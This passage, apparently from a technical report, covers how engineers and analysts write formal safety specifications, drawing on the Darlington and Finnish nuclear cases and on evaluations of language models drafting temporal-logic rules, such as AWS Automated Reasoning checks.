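Modular specifications were easier to plan and quicker to debug than incremental ones. The software also built controllers from them faster, and they ran into fewer problems with unrealisable rules. But people found the incremental method more natural and easier to use, and specifications written that way were easier to validate during development.

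This was an exploratory case study, so we can't assume the same differences would appear in a power station. In an earlier study, Ma’ayan and Maoz followed students through a semester-long workshop on synthesis and collected more than 500 versions of their specifications. Such research is better evidence about people learning to write specifications than about engineers who know a plant well.

The two methods can also work together, because the engineer and the analyst have different jobs. The engineer's main task is validation, so it makes sense to show the engineer one new rule at a time and ask what it would do on a particular night. The analyst can keep the rules for the burners, pumps and gauges in separate modules, which makes conflicts easier to trace. The analyst still has to combine the modules eventually, because a burner rule that is sensible on its own may be impossible to obey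 with the plant's valve.

### Repairing the boiler rule

To find out which interpretation the engineer meant, the analyst can ask about clock times instead of formulas: "The reading goes low at noon and stays low. When must the fire be out?" If the engineer answers five seconds past noon, they meant F[3,5]. The rule is still unsafe, because at 35 mm per second the water passes −400 mm about 4.3 seconds after noon.

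The deadline therefore has to fall between 3 seconds, when the controller has finished checking for a false dip, and 4.3. A 4-second limit gives

G(G[0,3] low → F[3,4] trip).

The level reaches −350 mm before the burners go out if it falls at 25 mm per second, and −390 mm if it falls at 35 mm per second, so the rule works at both rates. The corresponding FRETISH sentence is `if low_for_3s Controller shall within 1 second satisfy trip`, where the 1-second limit starts at the end of the 3 seconds.

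The controller now has only one second to put the fire out, but the boiler's fuel valve takes 3 seconds to close, so no controller could obey the rule. A realisability check could reveal this, but only if the assumptions included the valve's closing time. Waiting only 2 seconds wouldn't work either, because that version already failed at 35 mm per second. The owners would have to fit a valve that closes within a second, or find another way to recognise false dips.

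Even if they fit the faster valve, the rule leaves only 10 mm to spare at the higher rate, and any further fall after the trip could use that up. In the formula, "stays" also means without any interruption. If electrical noise lifts the reading above −250 mm for an instant after 2.9 seconds, the 3 seconds start again, and the burners can stay lit well after the engineer would have wanted them off.

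## Where power-plant engineers struggle and who should write the formulas

Nuclear engineers in Canada and Finland have worked with formal statements about control systems for decades, and their experience shows where a boiler engineer is likely to struggle. In Canada, a utility and its contractor wrote the statements, while in Finland outside analysts write them for the utilities and the regulator.

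### Why Canada's regulator wanted proof

Each of the four reactors at the Darlington station, east of Toronto, has two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, explain that these were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software, so the regulator had no experience of judging software-based ones.

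Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. The utility, Ontario Hydro, and its contractor, AECL, had already written and extensively tested the code. The regulator's staff thought it was unnecessarily complex, and the documents were too poor for anyone to review it properly. More testing couldn't settle the matter, because nobody can test every combination of inputs. David Parnas, a computer scientist whom the regulator hired in 1987, recommended a redesign. Ontario Hydro refused because the code had a good record and rewriting it might introduce new errors. In 1989 the two sides agreed to formally compare the code with a mathematical statement of its requirements.

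### Tables of conditions and results

Parnas's method uses tables instead of long formulas. For the illustrative boiler, a table for the controller's command might look like this:

| Condition | Command to the burners |
|---|---|
| Reading below −250 mm, held for 3 seconds | Trip |
| Reading below −250 mm, but not yet for 3 seconds | No change |
| Reading at or above −250 mm | Run |

Wassyng and Lawford's *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* gives two rules for the conditions C₁ to Cₙ in such tables. They must be disjoint, so that no two rows apply at once, which means Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ ("Cᵢ and Cⱼ") is false for any two different rows. They must also be complete, so that some row always applies, which means C₁ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ ("C₁ or … or Cₙ") is always true.

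The boiler's table is disjoint but not complete, because no row applies if the gauge stops sending a signal. The engineer can decide what should happen then without knowing any logic. The table's last row also relights the burners as soon as the reading recovers, before anyone has found out why they tripped. Neither rule would catch that fault, and only somebody who knows boilers would recognize it.

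For Darlington, at most three people at AECL wrote the requirements as tables, working from documents in English and pseudocode (informal, program-like notation). Staff at Ontario Hydro derived a second set of tables from the code itself. Another group compared the two sets and had to account for every difference. They did all this by hand, using Excel to lay out the tables. Richard Taylor, a consultant on the regulator's side, checked the proofs and ended up writing many of his own. He needed one to two months to learn the notation. The companies' staff thought it took a couple of days to become familiar with it and a couple of months to become proficient.

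### What the review cost and found

Craigen and colleagues put the verification effort at 35 person-years and its cost at a quarter of the roughly C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, including hardware. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, who often worked 60 to 70 hours a week on the review, puts its cost much higher, at over $18 million in one place and over $30 million in another. The $18 million is a rough estimate, apparently from multiplying 60 people by 60 hours a week, 52 weeks and $100 an hour. The survey's figures are at least consistent with each other, since C$4 million for 35 person-years comes to about C$114,000 per person-year.

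The delay probably cost more than the work. Problems with the shutdown software held up the operating licence by at least two or three months, and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest. (Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station.)

Most of the labour went into comparing tables by hand and learning a new method. At the busiest time, 25 to 30 people worked on the verification. Proof software and AI could now do most of the comparing.

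Those involved disagreed about the benefit. Parnas says the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety problem and that they had needed formal methods only to get the licence. Kelly thinks the spending did not increase safety. The tables for one fairly complex sample of 34 executable lines would have filled about 21 pages, yet the process did not cover the compiler or timing. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the engineers changed the code in a few places where safety was at stake. This supports Parnas's claim about errors, but it doesn't show that the tables were the cheapest way to find them. A separate hazard analysis of the same code, which the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had suggested, led to 42 changes, though it found no error that could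 have caused a hazard.

### Making the tables readable

The regulator licensed the station for full power in February 1990 but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that people could maintain it safely. Wassyng and Lawford, who worked on the redesign as consultants, report that domain experts found the 1989 tables "close to unreadable" and said they probably wouldn't use them.

Some small changes altered the experts' opinion. A newcomer suggested turning the tables sideways so people could read each row from left to right. The team replaced the special symbols around each name with a short prefix, such as *m* for something the computer measures and *c* for something it controls. The most important change was to put ordinary phrases in the cells and define each phrase exactly in a separate table.

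One of these phrases is about whether an operator has requested or cancelled a setting. Its table covers every combination of two buttons:

| ON button | OFF button | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

An engineer who wrote "ON requests the setting and OFF cancels it" would probably not think about an operator pressing both, but the completeness rule requires somebody to decide what happens in that case.

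Wassyng and Lawford think a notation that industry will accept is about as important as the formal method itself. They are describing their own project and ran no controlled test, but the project lasted 13 years and the sceptical readers had to use the result. In the redesign, Wassyng and colleagues wanted those readers, the nuclear engineers, to be able to read and understand the requirements, but not necessarily to write them.

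### Function blocks in Finland

Control engineers usually work with function block diagrams, in which each block performs one operation and lines carry signals between blocks. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), these diagrams are still the most common way to program reactor protection. They suit how control engineers think about a process, and a library of approved blocks spares them low-level programming. The boiler's engineer could draw the low-water trip with three blocks: one compares the reading with −250 mm, one waits until the reading has been low for 3 seconds, and one trips the burners.

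Such a diagram shows what the controller will do, which may not be what it should do. If the engineer also submitted the diagram as the requirement, the design would meet that requirement even if the diagram contained mistakes.

VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, has checked diagrams like these for nuclear projects since 2008. An analyst rebuilds the diagram as a model and writes formulas that it should satisfy. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach and returns a counterexample if a formula fails. By 2020, as Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, reports, VTT had found 66 confirmed design faults, including these:

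| Kind of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Equipment acts when it should not | 22 |
| The fault depends on exact timing, down to milliseconds | 20 |
| An operator does something wrong or at a bad moment | 18 |
| Several control systems interact badly | 8 |
| The logic freezes permanently | 5 |

Some faults belong to more than one kind. VTT judged some faults negligible, but others could have disabled a safety function or released radioactive material. The Finnish regulator believes model checking can find defects that are practically impossible to find by testing. *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* reports that VTT has since checked designs for the renewal of two older reactors, a project that began in 2020, and found similar faults. *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025) describes how newer techniques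 have also revealed faults in logic once thought too complex to check.

In *User-friendly formal specification languages*, Pakonen, Pang and colleagues (2016) collected 1,079 formulas from VTT's work for four clients between 2014 and 2016. Two analysts, not plant engineers, had written all of them, and each had about eight years of practical experience. About 60% of the formulas had the simple form G(p → q), meaning "always, if p then q", but 24% referred to a specific moment in the past or future.

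Pakonen and colleagues concluded that nine to eleven patterns, together with a graphical way to describe sequences, would cover 93% of the formulas. That is encouraging for plant engineers who want to write their own, but the study measured only how many finished formulas fit the patterns. Choosing the right pattern for an unfinished requirement is harder, and the study didn't test whether engineers could do it. They also found that drawings familiar to engineers tend to show a single course of events, while a requirement has to cover every possible one. To express this, drawing languages add features that are unfamiliar or even counterintuitive. They end by observing that if anyone had solved the problem, formal methods would be much more widely used.

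### What goes wrong, task by task

These two records document some of the difficulties directly. Others are inferences about what would happen if plant engineers took over work that analysts have done.

| Task | Likely problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from an empty page | The writer omits unwanted behaviour | Documented for requirements documents, inferred for engineers writing formulas |
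| Matching signals to variables | Names are cryptic, or one function's logic is scattered | Documented in both countries |
| Expressing time and exceptions | Careful readers interpret the same text differently | Documented at Darlington |
| Reading a long counterexample | The cause is hard to find | Documented for analysts, inferred for plant engineers |
| Fitting into existing documents | The formulas become one more version to reconcile | Documented at Darlington |
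| Signing for an unreadable statement | The engineer approves an explanation instead of the formula | Inferred |

**Starting from an empty page.** AECL's writers had some pages from an earlier aircraft project to imitate. An engineer without such an example would probably begin with what the controller should do. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (2021), Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman note that requirements documents usually leave out self-evident statements, such as that the system must not act without a reason. They suggest also writing the converse of each rule, so that if a request must lead to a response, a response should also imply a request.

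The boiler's rule says when the burners must trip, but nothing yet forbids the controller from tripping them on a healthy boiler. A mirror rule could be

G(trip → O low_for_3s),

where O ("once") means "now or at some earlier moment". This still needs an exception for planned shutdowns. It is also too weak, because a single genuine low reading last winter would excuse every false trip since. Pakonen and colleagues give a longer formula that requires a new request for each response, but an engineer new to temporal logic is unlikely to come up with it.

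**Matching signals to variables.** Darlington's old computers limited names in the software design to six characters. Kelly shows code in which the lower and upper limits for one signal are called LPAILL and LPAIHL. The review team had to match every variable in the requirements with one in the code, which added to the cost. In one Finnish case, the logic for choosing a single setting was spread across several safety functions. The boiler's engineer could also confuse the true level with the reading.

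Wassyng and Lawford call timing probably the most challenging issue of the project. The requirements gave a timing tolerance between each measurement and each output but did not mention certain calculations in between. One group concluded that these calculations could take any amount of time, while another argued that the tolerance for the whole path applied to them too. Both groups cited the precision of the mathematics in support, and the resulting design differed significantly from what the people verifying it expected.

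A short formula can also miss a case that its English version covers. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* includes the requirement "If VAR drops to a value below 10, ACT shall be set", with the formula

G((VAR > 10 ∧ X(VAR < 10)) → X ACT),

where X means "at the next step". Suppose VAR goes from 11 to 10 and then to 9. It never moves directly from above 10 to below 10, so the formula requires nothing. It was still good enough to expose a fault in a real design, but a proof of it would not establish the English requirement. Changing > to ≥ would fix this.

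**Reading a long counterexample.** A counterexample can run to tens of steps, which VTT's software replays on the function block diagram. Pakonen says the replay doesn't show where or why the rule fails, so even an analyst may have to work to find the cause. In one simplified example, operators should be able to return a setting to its low value once the temperature is normal. The model checker found a case in which they couldn't. The operator presses reset too early, while the temperature is still high, and the logic then withdraws the permission to reset when the temperature becomes normal. The original model had 56 blocks, and the check took 5 to 15 seconds. The analyst then reworked the counterexample into a more likely sequence of events, which required some idea of what operators really do.

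**Fitting into existing documents.** Darlington already had requirements in English and pseudocode, and the tables gave people another version to interpret. For the redesign, the team made the tables part of the official requirements, so they had no separate formal copy to keep up to date. They also tried to record the reason for each function. Some reasons from 15 to 20 years earlier had been lost, which led the team to include at least one requirement that later caused problems.

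Domain experts at Darlington objected to tables they couldn't read. An engineer with less influence or a closer deadline might sign off on them anyway, relying on the analyst's explanation. If the explanation is right and the formula is wrong, the signature gives false assurance. After the work on the redesigned software was finished, regulators chose one part of it and had the developers take them through it in detail, rather than reading everything. That can be a sensible check on competent people, but it requires somebody on each side who understands that part.

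### The engineer writes alone

If the engineer writes the formulas, no analyst can misunderstand the engineer's explanation, and the plant doesn't have to wait for an analyst. The main drawback is the training time. Darlington's estimates suggest that learning to read tables takes days and learning to work with them proficiently takes about two months. If an engineer needs 40 working days of training and then saves half a day of joint work on each rule (the half day is an invented figure), it takes 80 rules to recover the training time, so training makes little sense for an engineer who will write ten.

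Simple rules don't need that much training. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study from the physics laboratories CERN and GSI, recommends cause-and-effect tables for interlocks, which are rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold, such as "the fuel valve may open only if the fan is running and the door is shut". A table works for these rules because the output depends only on the present inputs. A boiler engineer could fill in dozens of them alone, or use the restricted English and patterns already described. A second person should still look for missing rows and rules, since engineers are unlikely to write down what they consider too obvious to say.

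### An analyst writes and the engineer reviews

VTT's work follows this division, and the faults it has found are the best evidence for any of the three arrangements. The analyst already knows the logic and can check a design that he or she did not help create. The Finnish utility Fortum values such checks because a nuclear control system is difficult to change once it is in service, and the regulator has to approve major changes. An analyst is therefore worth paying for when a late correction would be expensive or a licence depends on an independent opinion.

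The engineer's review is the weak point, and it suffers when analysts choose a notation for their own convenience, as they did in Darlington's first tables. The analyst also has to work out which requirements the documents omit, and may ask the engineer only about those that seem doubtful. With this division of work, the plant should budget for the engineer's reading time as well as the analyst's fee, and not accept a formula without a version the engineer can read.

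### The two write together

Working together takes the most staff time per rule because it occupies two people at once, but they can settle a misunderstanding before it becomes part of the specification. Wassyng and Lawford recall that some of their team thought the precision of the requirements had led to very early discussions with domain experts. The aircraft-engine team that used FRET had a similar experience when it asked the company's staff what their undefined terms meant.

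Lawyers and programmers have used this method with Catala, a programming language for turning legislation into code. They work in pairs and write the code for each passage of law beside that passage, so the lawyer can object while the programmer is still writing. This shows that an expert can take part without becoming a programmer. But a Catala pair starts from an agreed legal text, while a boiler engineer's exceptions may exist only in memory. Catala is therefore stronger evidence that joint writing is workable than that it would draw out everything an engineer knows.

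Joint writing is worth the effort for rules that involve time or exceptions, and for words that the two people may understand differently, but not for a simple interlock. It also makes their checks less independent, because both may overlook a mistaken idea they have agreed on.

Nobody in the Canadian or Finnish projects compared these arrangements on the same set of rules, so choosing the best one for a given plant is still a matter of judgment. For the boiler, a mixture seems sensible. The engineer could fill in the simple interlocks alone and work with the analyst on the low-water rule, including the false dips and the missing gauge signal. A different analyst could then write separate rules against low water and false trips without seeing the pair's version. If software finds a sequence of events that one version allows and the other forbids, the engineer can decide which is right by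 considering what the boiler should do in that case.

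## Using language models to draft models and specifications

A language model can do much of the writing in any of these arrangements. It can turn the engineer's sentence into a formula, fill in a first table of interlocks, or suggest parts of the world model, so that people correct a draft instead of writing one from scratch. The risk is that a draft can look finished before anyone has decided what it should contain.

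### From the plant's documents to a draft

Suppose the manual for the invented boiler includes the instruction "If the level signal is lost, trip the burners after a short delay." The language model first reads the manual, the alarm list and the incident log, and copies out every statement about the signal with its page number. If the documents don't cover something, it can ask the engineer.

It then proposes definitions and a formula. Meng, Lorch and colleagues, in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, describe how their system at GE Aerospace does this. A language model first replaces the details of a sentence with placeholders, which leaves a skeleton such as "If P1, then eventually P2". It translates the skeleton into temporal logic, and the software then matches each placeholder to a term in the project's glossary. For the boiler, the result might be

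G(G[0,d] lost → F[d,d+1] trip),

which means that once the signal has been missing for d seconds, the burners must be out within one more second. The manual gives no number, so the draft should leave d open.

The language model also lists what is unclear in the sentence, such as how long a "short delay" is, whether a reading frozen at one value counts as a lost signal, and whether the rule applies during start-up. For the frozen reading, it can offer two definitions of *lost* and a case where they give different answers: "The gauge shows exactly −200 mm for a full minute while the load is changing. Must the burners trip?" If the engineer says yes, the language model widens the definition, revises the formula and translates it back into English.

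The GE system gives two English versions of a formula. A language model writes a fluent one, and a fixed set of rules produces a clumsy one full of brackets. The clumsy version is more trustworthy, because a language model's paraphrase can hide a mistake by describing the intended formula instead of the actual one.

This kind of interactive translation goes back to nl2spec (2023), which let users work on translations of a formula's parts because these are easier to read than the whole. More recent systems involve several experts. In Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues' *IDEA2* (2026), a language model reads project documents and drafts the questions that a shared vocabulary of concepts should be able to answer. Experts vote and comment on each question. The model uses the comments to rewrite any question that doesn't get more votes for than against, and the experts vote again. Four experts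 from Unilever tried the system on scientific data standards. It suits a plant where the operators and designers work at different times, but voting is a poor way to settle factual questions, such as those about a gauge.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. It compares a chatbot's answers with an organisation's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the system works. The paper was first released in November 2025 and has since been revised.

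The system splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. For example, it turns "The admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular admission fee" into a rule that if isLowSeason is true, then admissionFee equals 0.75 times baseFee. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and removes duplicate rules.

The policy's owner can check the result without reading logic. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes this process for a mortgage policy. The system generates scenarios from the rules, and the owner marks each one as possible or impossible. If the rules allow something the owner considers impossible, the owner adds a note that the system can use to correct the rules. The owner also writes sample questions and answers with their expected verdicts,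 and can rerun these tests after every change. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a report links every rule to the statements it came from in the document.

When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models (three in the main tests) separately translate the exchange into logic. If their translations agree, the system checks the answer against the rules using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. The answer may follow from the rules, contradict them, or be true in some cases and false in others.

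An and colleagues give an example of an answer that depends on the case. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half the admission, but doing so caps the discount at 25%. Tax is 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it says no. The answer looks right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits. With 15 credits it costs just under $35.34, so the senior can get in. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, but the solver found the exception.

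### What the 99% measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The closest figure in the paper is 99.4% soundness, which An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions in which the system does not wrongly approve an answer. The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions.

A system that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness, so soundness has to be read alongside recall, the share of correct answers that the system approves. Recall was 14.9% (169 of 1,131). The system approved 179 answers in total, 10 of which were wrong. Overall, 42% of its decisions were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, judging the answers directly with extra time to reason, approved 55% of the correct answers but also 49 wrong ones.

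An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a human. The argument is reasonable for refunds and even more so for a boiler. But the figures measure the whole system, including the translation of each question and answer, so they don't show how many of the drafted rules were right.

A smaller test is more informative about drafting. An and colleagues had the system formalise Ryanair's refund policy and then had a person correct the rules, which took several hours. On 62 test cases, the corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. These numbers are small, and the person making the corrections had already seen about two-thirds of the tests. One mistake in the draft was a failure to connect a rule with its exceptions. The policy begins by saying that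 passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later, for example for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The draft included the rule and the exceptions but didn't link them. The policy also offers refunds after a five-hour delay without making clear whether this includes people who flew anyway, which only the airline can decide.

The launch post describes one use for utilities, a system for managing power cuts that AWS built with the consultancy PwC. It checks AI-written response plans against a utility's policies. The post names no utility and gives no measurements. Checking these plans is also very different from controlling a boiler, because the system checks statements about procedures, and its rules have no temporal operators for "always" or "within 4 seconds".

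### Results from 2025 and 2026

Published tests of drafting differ so much in their tasks and scoring that their results are hard to compare. The most relevant tests use requirements for physical equipment. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) formalises safety requirements for a dialysis machine and a pain-relief pump. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey, cites a study of smart electricity grids that reports F1, a score that falls when a draft contains wrong items or misses right ones.

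| Task | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 landing-gear requirements (Meng and colleagues) | Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024 | 9 right, 8 with one kind of error, 2 wrong |
| 64 dialysis requirements (Hall and Eiers) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 64 kept their meaning when translated into English and back |
| 144 pump requirements (Hall and Eiers) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 135 kept their meaning at first, all 144 after one repair |
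| Smart-grid requirements (cited by Beg and colleagues) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | F1 of 79% to 94% |

The landing-gear result is already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Meng and colleagues chose a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor so that companies could keep their data private. They note that it lags well behind the leading models. But they first reworded the requirements by hand to remove ambiguity, which made the task easier than a real one.

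Their scores also depend on a reference formula that a person wrote. One requirement states that in normal mode the valves that move the gear may operate only when all three doors are open. The reference formula has the form G(¬valve U (normal ∧ doors open)), and the system got full marks for reproducing it. Under the usual definition of "until", this formula also forbids the valves from operating outside normal mode and requires the doors to keep opening again for ever, neither of which the English requires. A better language model might therefore have lost marks for producing a more faithful formula.

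Hall and Eiers had no reference formulas. Translating into English and back shows that the language model is consistent, but if the first translation dropped an exception, the later ones would omit it too. They also altered 256 requirements, for example by changing a limit, and their comparison caught 249 of the changes. This shows that the formulas are sensitive to such faults, but not that the originals match what the machine's designers meant.

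One of Hall and Eiers's findings concerns two dialysis requirements. The first deals with the pressure in the vein falling below its lower limit, and the second requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The solver tested whether the first was redundant by leaving it out and taking all the other requirements as true. The second requirement then made the low pressure impossible, so the solver reported the first as redundant. Hall and Eiers treat such a report as a prompt for an engineer to look again, because deleting the requirement would remove the protection for when the pressure does fall. Treating the second requirement as a fact is the confusion between facts and wishes that Zave and Jackson warned about, and it can arise even when each formula is a good translation.

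Beg and colleagues conclude that language models do better on short, local statements than on complete specifications, which favours drafting one rule at a time. Performance also depends on the notation. In one set of tests in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-Next had an F1 of 0.76 when it wrote constraints for a Python library and 0.52 when it wrote them in DIMACS, a bare numeric format. A plant may therefore do better to have the language model write in a familiar notation and use ordinary software to convert the result.

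### Castillo-Effen's objection to "translation"

All these tests assume that the requirement contains the information needed to write the formula. Mauricio Castillo-Effen, who works in the aerospace industry, questioned this assumption in a talk at the September 2025 seminar that Chechik and colleagues summarise. He sees formalisation as a design process in which people gradually become more certain about what they want.

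To study the process, he had human participants and several configurations of AI agents explore a large range of designs for adaptable search-and-rescue drones, under the same objectives and constraints. He analysed their work using a theory of design that separates what a thing is for, how it behaves and what it consists of.

The agents produced well-formed documents, but they lost track of the context and handled uncertainty badly. They settled details too early, and one mistake in meaning led to others. Their concepts also drifted, so a term might change meaning by the end. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions" because they look like specifications but don't function as them. The human designers relied on unwritten context and reformulated the problem several times before formalising anything.

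In the boiler example, the false dips emerged only in the interview, so even a perfect translation of the engineer's first sentence could not have included them. An agent could also settle a detail too early by assuming that the fuel valve takes 3 seconds to close, when the owners have not yet decided whether to replace it.

The study is weak and ageing evidence about AI agents. Castillo-Effen called the results preliminary, and the summary gives neither the number of participants nor the names of the AI systems. Agents have improved a great deal since September 2025, and the best ones now probably retain context for much longer. But his argument about missing information doesn't depend on how capable the agents were. Even a more capable agent would have to elicit the missing information as well as translate, for instance by searching the plant's logs for alarms that cleared by themselves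 or by asking the engineer about them.

### Experts using a language model and non-experts relying on one

At the same seminar, Pamela Zave, Alcino Cunha and Eunsuk Kang called it a "good idea" for domain experts to use a language model as a collaborator when describing a domain, which includes building world models. The language model can help an expert get started, write the description in ordinary or formal language, answer questions about it, and point out edge cases the expert may have overlooked. The three called it a "bad idea" to encourage non-experts to do the same work with a language model's help, because non-experts can't properly evaluate its output.

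This is the judgment of three experienced researchers, not the result of a trial, but some evidence supports it. Ferrari and Spoletini cite an experiment in which GPT-4 modeled a system's goals from written descriptions. The output was plausible but often wrong, and spotting the errors took domain knowledge. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models surely make fewer such mistakes. The reason for the distinction still applies, because even when a draft is 95% correct, a non-expert can't tell which 5% to change.

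The distinction between experts and non-experts is less clear at a power station. The boiler's engineer is an expert on gauges but usually not on temporal logic, while the analyst knows temporal logic but usually not gauges. Either of them working alone with a language model would rely on it for half of the job. The engineer can safely use the model to explore what might go wrong with a gauge, but needs the analyst, or at least an exact English translation of the formula, before accepting it.

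A second group at the seminar discussed language models for specifications more generally. It favoured using them to draft specifications, explain the drafts and offer several interpretations of an ambiguous requirement, but strongly rejected using them for the verification itself. Amazon's system divides the work similarly, using language models for translation and a solver for verification.

### Numbers that nobody supplied

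A language model that has to produce a complete formula for the lost signal may write 10 seconds for the "short delay", a plausible value that may be common in other plants. But if the signal fails while the water is at −200 mm and falling at 25 mm per second, the tubes start to overheat after 8 seconds, before the controller acts.

A wrong number in a draft is hard to spot because it looks like a right one. The most reliable sign is that nobody can find it in a document or remember saying it, so every number should have a link to its source or a label showing that the language model proposed it. Variable descriptions should also state units. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that if a variable counts months and its description doesn't mention this, the system may record two years of service as 2 instead of 24.

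Time limits caused every error in the landing-gear test. For a door that stays closed for "more than 7 seconds", the small model had to write one condition for each second, up to the eighth. It wrote the eighth twice and left out the seventh. Larger models are much less likely to miscount, and in metric temporal logic the limit is a single number, so the model doesn't have to count. Choosing the wrong delay for this boiler is a different kind of mistake, which better models will avoid only if they have the plant's data or ask for it.

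### Guesses that leave no trace

A language model can also choose one meaning of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity. To find such cases, Hall and Eiers had Claude formalise each dialysis requirement five times, then used a solver to check whether the versions were equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, they were not. One requirement was that the temperature of the dialysis fluid be between 33 °C and 40 °C. Some versions allowed both end points, some allowed neither, and some allowed only 40 °C. The solver returned 33 °C and 40 °C as the temperatures on which the versions disagreed.

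This is a good way to find questions for an expert, who can answer "Is exactly 40 °C acceptable?" without knowing logic. Hall and Eiers instead had the language model rewrite the 12 requirements until its versions agreed, and then showed the user the result. All 12 soon had a single meaning, but that shows only that the new wording was clear. For a safety limit, the expert should choose the meaning before the model starts rewriting.

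Repeated drafting doesn't reveal a guess that the language model makes every time. If all five drafts of the boiler rule use 10 seconds, or all five ignore frozen readings, the solver finds no disagreement. More capable language models may guess more consistently, which would make this test less sensitive even as the drafts improve. Requiring a list of assumptions with every draft helps, as does asking a second language model or a person to name cases that the draft doesn't cover.

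AWS advises customers to have a language model rewrite long documents as if-then rules before uploading them. It warns that the model may invent rules or lose important exceptions, and tells customers to compare the result with the original. AWS also advises starting with one section of a document, which makes the comparison manageable.

### One language model on both sides of the proof

The seminar's participants were concerned that a single language model writing both the specification and the code could make the same mistake in both, and they recommended using a variety of models so that they can check each other. For example, a model might write both the boiler's low-water rule and the controller's code so that the time limit counts from the end of the 3-second wait instead of from the first low reading. A proof would show that the code meets the rule, but the burners would stay lit for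 several seconds too long.

The project's own checks don't reveal such an error, because each compares one product of the misunderstanding with another. A proof that succeeds on the first attempt may even be a reason to look more closely. Somebody can find the error by comparing the rule with something the language model didn't write, such as the plant's records or an engineer's judgment about a particular night.

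Amazon's system wrongly approved 27 answers when it used one translation of each. When it required three translations to agree, the number fell to 10, but recall also fell, from 28% to 15%. The fault in those 10 cases may have been in the rules, which all three translations shared, in which case another translation of the answer could not have corrected it. Different language models are also trained on much of the same text and may share its mistakes. For the boiler, it would be safer if a person wrote the safety specification, or at least its limits, and a language model wrote the code.

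Tests lose their independence in a similar way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that keeps revising the rules until they pass the owner's tests. This saves work, but once the system has used a test to change the rules, passing that test is weak evidence that the rules are right. An owner who uses it should hold back some tests and run them only at the end.

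### Experts who stop reading

An and colleagues ran Amazon's system on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules. An expert who spent two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours to read them all. If 99.5% of the rules were correct, about seven would be wrong, and the expert would typically approve about 200 correct rules before reaching a wrong one. Few people stay alert under those conditions. Better drafts make this worse, because a tired reader has less reason to expect an error when errors are rarer.

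An expert who approves rules too quickly, stops commenting after the first few pages, and accepts almost everything may not be checking the language model's draft carefully. An analyst can test for this by adding a few deliberate errors, with the expert's prior agreement, and counting how many the expert catches. If the expert misses half of them, their approval of the other rules is weak evidence that those rules are correct. The analyst must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the draft.

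Shorter batches help, and AWS tells its customers that ten well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones. The form of the draft also makes a large difference. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules that control who may open which files in a cloud system. They found that language models explained the rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool writes a plain summary, measures it against the exact rules, and discards it if it is not faithful enough. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. Access rules are simpler than the rules for a boiler and involve no physics, but the result suggests that reviewers approve drafts inattentively partly because of what they are given to read.

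## Checking that the formal statement means what the expert meant

Suppose the owners of the illustrative boiler fit the faster fuel valve, and the engineer and the analyst settle on the rule

G(G[0,3] low → F[3,4] trip),

where *low* means that the reading is below −250 mm. If the reading goes low and stays low for 3 seconds, the burners must be out at some moment in the following second. Before anyone proves that the controller obeys this rule, the engineer has to confirm that it is the right one. The obvious way is to explain the symbols, show the engineer the formula and ask. Experiments suggest that the answer would be worth little.

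### Judging a formula by reading it

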